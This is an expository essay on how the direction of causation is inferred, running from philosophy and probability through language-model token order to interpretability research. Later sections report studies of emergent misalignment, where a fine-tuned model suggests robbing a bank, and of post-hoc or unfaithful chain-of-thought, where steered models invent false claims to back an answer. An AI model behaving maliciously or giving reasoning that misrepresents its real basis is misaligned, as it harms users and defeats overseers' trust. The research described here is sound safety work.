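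Huw Price explains the direction of causation by the standpoint of agents like us. He and Peter Menzies proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for an agent to bring about B. We remember the past and deliberate about the future, so we hold the past fixed when we consider our options. Price argues that an agent who deliberated in the opposite direction in time would draw the arrows the other way.

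Earthquakes had causes long before there were agents, which is an obvious objection to explaining causation in terms of agency. Menzies and Price reply that their account extends to events that resemble ones an agent could bring about. "Bringing about" also sounds causal, but they think people learn what it means from the experience of acting, before they have any theory of causes. It is harder to explain why all known agents act to affect later events rather than earlier ones. If a physical asymmetry explains this, that asymmetry looks like a better candidate than agency for the basis of causal direction.

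Hans Reichenbach looked for the direction of causation in patterns of probability. In a 1956 book, he argued that when two events correlate and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that makes them independent once it is known. Separate effects of one cause usually correlate, as rain and sprinkler use do because of the season, whereas separate causes of one effect usually don't. Daniel Hausman and others later developed similar accounts. This approach doesn't require an agent, and it relies on the same pattern that search procedures use to find colliders.

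But the pattern is often missing. An isolated pair of variables has no third variable to form it, and Markov equivalent graphs share the same patterns. Stern and Eva's dog bite example shows that even a known outside cause may not help. Spirtes's two sums are also awkward for Reichenbach, because they correlate without any common cause. A defender could say that direction depends on the patterns in the world as a whole, including variables nobody has recorded. This would answer most of the objections, but it would make the account very hard to test.

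David Hume's much older proposal makes the earlier event the cause by definition. This gives an answer whenever the order is known. But it rules out simultaneous and backward causation without argument, and it would defeat Reichenbach's purpose, which was to explain the direction of time itself. The visible order can also mislead. In an example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia, someone buys a laptop bag before the laptop, to carry the laptop home safely, even though the decision to buy the laptop led to the decision to buy the bag.

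### Deriving an order from a set of possibilities

All these accounts take the variables as given. In 2021 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed finite factored sets, a framework that starts from a finite set of possibilities instead. A variable is any way of sorting the possibilities into groups. The two-variable rain example has four possibilities, and besides "rain" and "wet" we can define "match", which is true if the pavement is wet after rain or dry after a dry night.

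A factorisation is a set of variables, called factors, where every combination of their values picks out exactly one possibility. Rain and wet form a factorisation. So do rain and match (whether rain and wet agree), since knowing both tells us whether the pavement is wet. Wet and match form a third. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. X comes before Y if Y's history contains all of X's and at least one more factor. Two variables whose histories share no factors are independent whenever the factors are independent.

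In the original table, match has probability 0.9 after a rainy night and 0.9 after a dry one, so rain and match are independent. Wet and match are not. The probability of a match is 9/13 when the pavement is wet and 36/37 when it isn't. Suppose we assume that the independence of rain and match is no coincidence and that their histories have no factor in common. The order then follows in two steps:

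1. Wet and match together determine rain, so every factor in rain's history is in the history of wet or of match. None is in match's history, so all of them are in wet's.
2. By the same reasoning, all of match's history is in wet's. Wet's history therefore contains at least one factor that rain's doesn't, and rain comes before wet.

Ordinary independence tests on the two variables can't determine which comes first, but testing a third variable, Match, which is computed from them, gives a direction. Match plays the same role as the noise in an additive noise model, and the assumption that its independence is not a coincidence is a form of faithfulness.

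The framework also handles variables linked by definition. If HDL and LDL are the factors, total cholesterol comes after both because its history contains both. But "before" is weaker than "causes". In the rain example, match comes before wet just as rain does, which makes sense only if match stands for whatever determines whether the pavement is wet when it rains and dry when it doesn't.

The inference is also fragile because it depends on the pavement matching the weather equally often after rainy and dry nights. If dew wetted the pavement after two dry nights in ten instead of one, the probability of a match would be 0.9 after rain and 0.8 otherwise. Matching would then depend on whether it had rained, and the argument would give no order, even though rain would still cause wetness.

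## Do the arrows in a language model's probability formula mean causes?

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model's probability formula is the chain rule with no conditioning variables dropped. As a Bayesian network, it has one variable for each position in the text and an arrow from every position to every later one. Engineers call such models "causal", but they mean only that each prediction uses earlier tokens and no later ones. The graph is fully connected, so every order of the positions gives a Markov equivalent graph, and a model that started with the last token and worked backwards could represent the same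 distribution.

*Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) gives an example that is easy to check by hand. Suppose the 81 multiplications of two digits from 1 to 9 are equally likely, and one of them is the line 3 × 4 = 12. When the line is read forwards, each factor has probability 1/9 and the answer is then certain, so the line has probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81. When it is read backwards, the first digit is 2, and 12 of the 81 lines end in 2. Four of those 12 have a 1 before the 2, and one of those four has 4 as its second factor, which makes the first factor certain. The probability is 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4, which is also 1/81.

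### Training models to read backwards

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained pairs of models that were identical except that one predicted the next token and the other predicted the previous one. They compared the models' loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the token that occurred. If both models in a pair had learned the true distribution, they would have the same loss.

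The forward models did slightly better. With 405 million parameters and 256 tokens of context, the loss for English was 2.880 forwards and 2.902 backwards, a difference of 0.76 per cent. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 5.6 and 5.5 per cent for the right token. For French, the difference in loss was 2.65 per cent. At this size, the forward model had the lower loss in all eight languages of the main experiments. The gap grew with context length and generally with model size, and the smallest English model did slightly better backwards.

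Their explanation is that some calculations are much harder to undo than to do. They trained models on lines containing two prime numbers below 100,000, the smaller one first, followed by their product. The primes and the product determine each other, so a perfect model would have the same total loss, 17.64, in either direction.

| | Smaller prime | Larger prime | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
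| Perfect model, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 0 | 17.64 |
| Trained model, forwards | 8.98 | 8.67 | 4.55 | 22.2 |
| Perfect model, backwards | 0 | 0 | 17.64 | 17.64 |
| Trained model, backwards | 0.02 | 8.41 | 21.56 | 30.0 |

The forward model learned to multiply, though imperfectly. The backward model had to factorise the product to find the larger prime, and it made almost no progress on this. Once it had that prime, finding the smaller one was easy.

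Ordinary language contains little factorising, so Papadopoulos and colleagues also offer a more general mechanism. Suppose a line contains 25 random bits followed by 25 bits computed from them. The first computed bit copies the first random bit, and each later one records whether two neighbouring random bits differ. A model reading forwards can predict each computed bit from at most two earlier bits, but a model reading backwards needs all 25 computed bits to predict the last random bit. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that people can pass on only those changes to a language that are easy to learn in the forward direction, so languages end up easier to predict forwards. They tested the learning part of this explanation on artificial languages made of bits, but the part about how human languages evolved is still a conjecture.

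The direction in which a language model predicts text better needn't be the causal one. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal Blessing*, trained models on four-digit multiplications written with either the factors or the product first. Forward models did better when the factors came first, and backward models did better when the product came first. The arithmetic was the same, so the advantage came from the order in which it was written. Ordinary sentences can also put an effect before its cause, as in "the pavement was wet because it had rained".

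### Later experiments

Larger models show a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues at Apple trained models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the backward models had losses 2.1 to 2.4 per cent higher than the forward ones. Even so, the backward models did better on 4 of 11 multiple-choice tests. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the larger backward model scored 31.7 per cent and the forward model of the same size scored 25.0 per cent. On HellaSwag, which tests how everyday situations continue, the same backward model scored 49.2 per cent and the forward model 71.6 per cent.

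The forward and backward models also used different scoring rules, which complicates the comparison. The forward models scored each answer by its probability given the question, and the backward models scored it by the probability of the question given the answer. Only the forward rule favours common phrases, which Zhang and colleagues recognise as one possible reason for the wins.

In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that if a model's probabilities are right, its loss is the same for every fixed order of the tokens. They then trained 27 models on neuroscience papers. Forward models did slightly better than backward ones, with a larger gap at larger sizes, and models that read the tokens in a fixed scrambled order did much worse than either. They criticise several earlier studies, including Papadopoulos and colleagues', for retraining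 the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) on reversed text. But Papadopoulos and colleagues did that only as an extra check, and the stricter experiment also showed an advantage for forward models.

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a backward model with 7 billion parameters. It solved 1.2 per cent of the problems in a programming test, while a matching forward model solved 13.4 per cent. By the chain rule, the tokens' average uncertainties add up to the same total in both directions, so the gap can't be explained by the paper's argument that earlier text is on average more informative about a token than later text. The two directions differ in how easily a network can learn to use the information.

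*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) makes the opposite mistake. It correctly states that the best achievable loss is the same for a text and its reversal, but it also predicts nearly indistinguishable learning curves, which the experiments above contradict.

A second paper, *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025), replaces language with 40,000 pairs of random strings. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learned to predict the second string from the first (forward) or the first from the second (reverse). It did equally well in both directions when each string had one partner. When five first strings shared each second string, its loss (prediction error) was 1.16 higher in reverse, after subtracting the unavoidable uncertainty about which of the five was right. Sahasrabudhe attributes much of this gap to the architecture,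 since a simpler network had a gap of only 0.22. But the transformer's total reverse loss hardly changed, from 3.60 to 3.68, while its forward loss fell from 3.60 to 0.91. Sharing partners had cut the number of different strings to memorise in the forward task from 40,000 to 8,000, which could account for much of the gap.

Order also affects which questions a trained model can answer. A joint distribution determines both P(B | A) and P(A | B), but a forward model directly outputs only the probability of later text given earlier text. Models that have learned "A is B" often fail to complete "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74 per cent in reverse. When models could choose from a list of answers, the reverse questions were no harder, so the link between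 A and B was stored but hard to retrieve.

The same problem arises outside language. *Selecting Optimal Variable Order in Autoregressive Ising Models* (2026) studies networks of two-valued variables that interact only in pairs. Any ordering of the variables can represent such a network, but the conditional probabilities may involve interactions among three or more variables, and their complexity depends on the ordering.

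### Reading text and writing it

The arrows have a causal meaning when a model generates text. The model picks each token using the ones before it, so changing a token can change later ones but not earlier ones. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats generation as a causal model in this sense, and *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes interventions on the prompt or the model's weights.

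These arrows describe how the model writes. They don't describe the events in the story or how a person wrote the training text, since a novelist may choose the ending first. This difference matters because the model estimates its probabilities from text by people who often knew things that aren't on the page, then applies them to text it has produced without that knowledge.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A program learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

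In the records, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. As predictions about the expert, these probabilities are perfect. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

Now the program imitates the expert. It has no information about the prize, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then conditions on "box 1" as if the expert had chosen it, the same formula gives a probability of 1 that the prize is there. It would have been just as certain about box 2. But a random choice carries no information about the prize, so the right probability is

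P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = P(prize in box 1) = ½

Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. The prize's location is a hidden common cause of the expert's choice and the result, and choosing at random removes the arrow from location to choice. The calculation depends on that arrow's direction, which can't be inferred from the records. If opening a box made the prize appear in it, the records would look the same, but the arrow would run from choice to location and the right answer would be 1.

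### Why failure doesn't correct the error

Experience doesn't always correct the program, because its own choices sometimes outweigh the results. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should count against machine 3, because it is three times as likely if some other machine is best. But if the imitator also treats its own choice as the expert's, that choice favours machine 3 by six to one over any particular rival. Together, the choice and the loss favour machine 3 by two to one, so the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 even after losing. In one simulated run it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, though it won only five times and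 machine 1 was the best. Another run got stuck mostly on machine 2, and a third happened to settle on machine 1. When the imitator ignored its own choices as evidence, all three runs ended up mostly on machine 1.

For a language model, the choices are the tokens it generates. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the text now contains what would normally be good evidence for Maxwell, and later sentences build on the guess. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested the effect of adding one sentence, phrased as the model's own second thoughts, that endorsed its second-choice move. Even when the model had given its original choice a probability of at least 0.95, it switched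 to that move in 62.5 per cent of cases. Text in a model's own voice evidently has a strong influence on its choices, though the test doesn't show that hidden common causes are the reason.

The delusion disappears if the model can see everything the expert relied on. Someone who already knows where the prize is learns nothing more about its location from the choice of box, no matter who chooses. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the context reveals most of the hidden information.

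### Which data teach the difference

To avoid the delusion, a model has to treat its own past actions as interventions and everything else as observations. The formula then omits the factor for each action the model chose, as in the truncated factorisation. For example, a chatbot would treat the user's words, but not its own, as evidence about the user's situation.

A model can learn this from an expert who is available during training. The model acts first, then the expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what they would have done. Training raises the probability the model gives to the expert's action, but the history keeps the model's own action and its real result. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching.

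Recordings of the expert aren't enough, however many there are. If the expert opened box 2 in a recording and the model picks box 1, the recording doesn't show what the model would have found. Another recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place that time. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone, which requires assumptions about the hidden causes.

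Douglas and colleagues show that the model's own experience can replace the expert. If the program opens boxes at random and records what it finds, box 1 contains the prize half the time, and ordinary training on these records gives the right answer. The random choices work like a randomised experiment. But if half the training data come from the expert and the program can't tell which half, it will learn a probability of ¾, which is wrong for both sources.

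They tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten positions of the code are always the same and five change from game to game, and the experts in the training data know the whole code. A small model trained on their games learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. Further training on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, cut a measure of the delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, but a model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time, so the experts' records were still useful for learning the game.

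The new data need to include real results. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's output to its training text without checking it against such results only confirms the model's errors. Chatbots get feedback on their own answers during reinforcement learning. This should reduce the delusion, but probably less where the people or programs giving the feedback can't tell whether an answer is true.

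Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error about future actions. In a card game with three rounds, a player who starts with a heart wins half the time whatever happens next, and a player who starts with a diamond wins only by playing two more. Among random players, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will usually start with a heart too, even though three diamonds always win. Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games raises its probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and eventually towards 1.

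### A Bayesian network behind the text

The network of tokens has variables only for words, not for rain or prizes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes thinking of a language model as "a sort of Bayes net" with hidden states that stand for aspects of the world. The world influences what people write, and the way text is collected and filtered determines what reaches the model. The paper compares this process to a camera, because the model receives only what the camera records.

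On this view, a prompt is an observation. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced that text, then predicts what text would come next in such a world. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, for example, the treasure was probably there yesterday. The order of the tokens isn't the order of events, so even the date of a text is a hidden state that the model has to estimate.

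Hubinger and colleagues stress that a prompt can't set a fact directly. It can condition the model on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there. For the same reason, a prompt isn't an intervention on the world it describes. In the rain example, a report that someone covered the pavement should leave the probability of rain unchanged only if people cover pavements regardless of the weather. If they mostly do it when the forecast is bad, the report is evidence of rain.

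The proposal doesn't specify which way the arrows between the hidden states point, because reports of ordinary weather fit rain → wet and wet → rain equally well. Text about tarpaulins, hoses and experiments may fit one direction better, but that depends on what people wrote and what the model learned from it.

It's also uncertain whether a given model contains such states. Hubinger and colleagues find this picture plausible for current language models, but they list several alternatives, including a loose collection of heuristics and an agent with its own goals. Even if they are right, the arrows in their network run from the world to the text, and the model calculates in the opposite direction, from the text it receives to an estimate of the world.

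## How can one tell what inside an AI model causes its behaviour?

Researchers can inspect and alter the inside of a language model, so they don't have to work out what it is doing from its text alone. The model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, one layer after another. The program determines which activations feed into which, so at this level we know the causal graph exactly. Researchers can also run experiments easily, by setting an activation to any value, rerunning the model on the same input and comparing the outputs.

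That graph does little to show whether a model gave bad advice because it was playing a villain. A concept such as "villain" usually corresponds to a pattern across many activations, and each activation takes part in many patterns, so researchers first have to decide which pattern represents the concept. The order of the layers doesn't always show the direction of influence between two concepts. If traces of both appear in several layers, an early trace of each may influence a later trace of the other. If both appear only in the same layer, neither can influence the other, and any correlation between them comes from earlier activity that influences both.

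### Reading a concept and changing it

A probe is a small program that learns to predict a concept from a model's activations. Suppose a toy network refuses rude messages. It copies the message's rudeness, 1 or 0, into two hidden units, but only the left one affects whether it refuses.

| Test | Left unit | Right unit |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts rudeness from the unit | always right | always right |
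| Someone replaces the unit's value with its value from a polite message | the network stops refusing | nothing changes |

The right unit and the refusal have a common cause, so they correlate perfectly although neither influences the other. A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it.

The replacement in the second row is called activation patching. Steering, another common intervention, adds a fixed list of numbers to a layer's activations, shifting them in the same direction whatever their original values. Patching sets a variable, as in Pearl's do(X = x), while steering is a soft intervention because the original activations still affect the result. Both can be imprecise, since the activations they alter may also represent other concepts.

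### A persona behind bad behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it respond maliciously in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training a model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

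Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples per subject. They then gave each copy 44 unrelated prompts and had another model grade the answers. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice first suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

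To find candidate causes, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million directions, called latents, of which 64 were active at any one token. The search had three steps:

1. Compare each latent's average activity before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 that look most promising.
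2. Steer the original model with each of these latents, and keep the ones that make it misaligned.
3. Steer the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction, and check whether they become less misaligned.

The comparison in step 1 finds only correlations, while the other two steps are experiments. For each latent, Wang and colleagues used the strongest push that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Ten latents passed. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play a character without rules.

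| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 0% |
| Original, steered with "toxic persona" | 57% |
| Original, steered with "sarcastic advice" | 43% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 20% |
| Fine-tuned on bad advice, eight datasets | 56–71% |

Steering alone produced about as much misalignment as most of the bad-advice training. The latent can therefore cause misalignment, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning works through it. Strong enough steering might produce the same behaviour through a mechanism that training never uses, and OpenAI concedes that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument". Steering in the opposite direction is better evidence of whether fine-tuning works through the latent. It almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, where the latent is probably only part of the cause.

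Wang and colleagues also have evidence about why training would strengthen this latent. When they steered the original model towards it, without any training, the model became better at predicting the text of every bad-advice dataset and worse at predicting almost all the good-advice ones. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to predict its training text better, and activating the latent is one way to do that when the text is bad advice. This supports the idea that training on bad advice strengthens the persona, which then causes broad misbehaviour.

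The latent is also useful as a warning sign, for which a correlation is enough. Its activity rose when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

### Other causes of the same behaviour

The search could have missed something, because it tested only latents whose activity had changed a lot. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that these needn't be the latents that cause the behaviour. The direct test would be to replace each latent's activity with its average and measure how much less probable a bad answer becomes, but that requires a separate run for each of two million latents. They use an approximation instead:

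effect of the replacement ≈ −(slope of the loss) × (activity − average activity)

If the answer's loss falls by 0.2 for each extra unit of a latent's activity, and the latent is 3 units above its average, then replacing its activity with the average should raise the loss by about 0.6. One calculation gives this slope for every latent. The estimate can be poor if the slope changes between the actual activity and the average, so researchers still check the leading candidates by steering.

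In a model trained on bad health advice, this method picked out a different latent, labelled "provocative", which is most active on heated political argument. Steering a well-behaved model with it raised misalignment by 53 percentage points, more than any other latent tested in that experiment. The same latent was the strongest cause of a different fault, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't.

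Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens some latents and weakens others. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes an "assistant persona" latent that is most active at the start of the chatbot's reply. Restoring it cut misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested. But many of the latents that can repair a misaligned model in this way can do little to make an aligned model misaligned, so a latent that stops a behaviour need not be what caused it.

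The experiments therefore establish several causes, none of which explains everything. "Toxic persona" is one useful description of what changed, but someone using a different dictionary of latents might have divided the same activity differently.

### When does a simple diagram describe a network?

A more ambitious goal is to describe a network's whole method for a task as a small causal diagram. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard for when such a description is true. A 2024 survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, credits Geiger and colleagues with first using this idea to interpret AI models.

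The standard requires a map from the neural network's states to values of the diagram's variables. Changing a variable in the diagram must have the same effect as making the corresponding change in the neural network. This is close to the condition in *Abstracting Causal Models* for merging variables safely, with activations as the detailed variables.

For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of letters and should answer yes if the letters match in both pairs or in neither. A possible diagram has one variable for "the first pair matches", one for "the second pair matches", and an arrow from each to the answer.

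To test the diagram, a researcher runs the network on A A B B, where both pairs match, and on A C B D, where neither does. The right answer is yes both times. The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the activity that supposedly represents "the first pair matches" with the corresponding activity from the second run. According to the diagram, the network should now behave as if only the second pair matched, and answer no. Neither original run gave that answer, so the network couldn't pass the test by repeating either output. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the diagram's score is the percentage of swaps in which the network gives the answer the diagram predicts.

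A variable rarely has its own set of neurons, so researchers often convert a layer's activations to new coordinates, swap some of the coordinate values and convert the result back. A computer searches for the coordinates that give the highest score. The usual method allows only linear maps, which amount to rotating the axes.

### One small network, thousands of explanations

A perfect score would be more convincing if only one diagram could get it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one could in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

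A network could compute this function in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either holds. The two methods always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give every right answer when everything else is removed. They found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical operation and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also did the reverse, starting from two candidate methods and looking for places in the network that passed every interchange test. They found 159, with at least one for each method.

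One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0 when neither of its two inputs is 1, 1 when only one of them is, and 2 when both are. If we treat any activity above 0.5 as "true", the neuron computes "at least one input is 1". If we set the threshold at 1.5 instead, it computes "both inputs are 1", even though the neuron and its effects haven't changed.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the benefit levelled off after four tasks.

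This differs from the ambiguity between Markov equivalent graphs, which interventions can resolve. Here the researchers could intervene on anything and knew the complete graph of neurons, but they didn't know which variables to describe it with.

Some of the explanations may not conflict. Two circuits that can each produce the behaviour alone might be backups for each other. The competing interpretations of a single circuit are harder to reconcile, because they are different accounts of what the same neurons compute.

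Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses, including the pragmatic one of accepting any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and allows someone to control it. In an earlier dispute, Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use and so give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting explanation still works for prediction and control. This is reasonable if the aim is to adjust a model in familiar situations, but less reassuring if the aim is to know what it will do in new ones, where two explanations that have agreed so far may make different predictions.

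People who want a single explanation need stricter criteria. Many candidate circuits tie for smallest or differ by only one neuron, so choosing the smallest isn't enough. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter. They don't prove that this would leave only one explanation. It's also unclear how far results from such tiny networks apply to language models, though the researchers did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

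### Maps that make any diagram fit

A map from activations to concepts can also do the work that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be as complicated as one likes, every diagram that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The proof makes some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
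- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of steps in the diagram.

Roughly, the activations still contain all the information in the input, so a complex enough map can read any variable from them, even one the network doesn't compute. After a swap, the map can convert the result into whichever activations produce the output the diagram requires.

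Sutter and colleagues then showed that a computer can find such maps in practice. Their task was to predict the next word in a sentence. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". Their diagram has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the diagram scored 100 per cent on untrained language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the method must have come from the map.

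One remedy is to allow only linear maps. With these, the score was close to perfect only after the model had been trained, and it rose roughly as the model's ability did. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively encouraging but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even linear maps may learn part of the task. Other researchers have found concepts that networks don't store linearly, which a linear map would miss.

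Another approach is to report how the score changes as the map becomes more complex. Researchers had the same debate earlier about probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a concept for itself, and it ended without an agreed rule. A third option is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues found the map using one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. Testing on new inputs seems the most useful check, especially alongside a comparison with an untrained network. If a diagram fits the untrained network equally well, its fit is no evidence about what training produced.

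This problem affects the steering experiments on GPT-4o less. Steering adds one fixed direction and measures the model's ordinary answers, so a flexible map cannot produce the result. The theorem casts more doubt on claims about what a network computes than on claims about how it responds to an intervention.

### Does written reasoning cause the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may not show why a model answered as it did. The answer can't have caused the reasoning, which comes first, but a hidden decision made before the first word of reasoning could have caused both, as a drop in air pressure causes a barometer's fall and then a storm. Researchers call such reasoning post-hoc.

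Changing the text should have different effects under the two possibilities. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) introduced the standard tests, which cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or replace it with meaningless filler, then check whether the answer changes. The amount of post-hoc reasoning varied considerably between tasks. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes a version that works through one chain at a time. If a model gives the same answer after step 3 of 8 as at the end, the last five steps count as unfaithful.

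In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced models' reasoning steps with random ones but left the question unchanged. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4 and for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

| Task | GPT-4, own steps | GPT-4, random steps | R1, own steps | R1, random steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 27.8 |
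| Multiplication | 81.6 | 4.0 | 99.0 | 65.2 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 94.6 | 93.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 68.6 | 63.7 | 79.9 | 63.7 |

GPT-4's written reasoning had almost no effect on its answers to addition problems but was decisive for multiplication. The same model can therefore fit either causal graph, depending on the task. R1's answers depended on its written reasoning in every task Fu and colleagues tried, which they attribute to its training by reinforcement learning.

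R1 also writes a longer "thinking" passage before these steps. Replacing only that passage lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, but this doesn't show that the passage is useless. The experiment held the later steps fixed, and R1 had written them with the help of the original passage. In a chain from thinking to steps to answer, fixing the steps blocks the effect of the thinking, so we would expect this result even if the thinking were essential.

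R1's poor score for addition with random steps also has more than one possible explanation. R1 may need its written steps to add, or it may be able to add without them but follow whatever steps it is given. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) separate these possibilities by both removing the reasoning and replacing it with a misleading version. They tested five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Removing the reasoning changed no more than 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need it to reach their answers. Yet on questions about whether a statement contains an anachronism, misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers.

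### Looking for the earlier decision

Cox and colleagues also looked for the hidden decision itself. They recorded each model's activations just before it began to reason, then subtracted the average for questions it went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes". They used the difference as a probe. The table shows how well the probe separated the two groups on new questions (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

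| Task | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 |
| Social judgements | 0.993–0.998 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where most of the models also gained a lot from writing out their reasoning. Their answers there were apparently not fixed before they began writing.

Cox and colleagues also steered the models along the same direction to test whether it caused the answer rather than only correlating with it. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large pushes in random directions. Some steered models produced false statements that supported the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Others produced correct reasoning and then an answer that didn't follow from it. In a separate test on a reasoning model,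 steering rarely changed the answer.

These results show that the direction influences answers, but they don't fully show that an early decision does. The steering continued at every token the model wrote, so it could have acted on the reasoning or directly on the final answer. A cleaner experiment would change the activations only before the reasoning starts. Researchers could then keep the reasoning text the same to see how much of the effect occurs without changes to that text.

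An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because a model may be able to reach the same conclusion with or without the text. Removing the text then makes no difference, even if the model normally uses it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that answers stay the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model starts with a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning is more common when the initial belief is weak. Since the strength of the belief affects both measurements, neither is a good substitute for the other.

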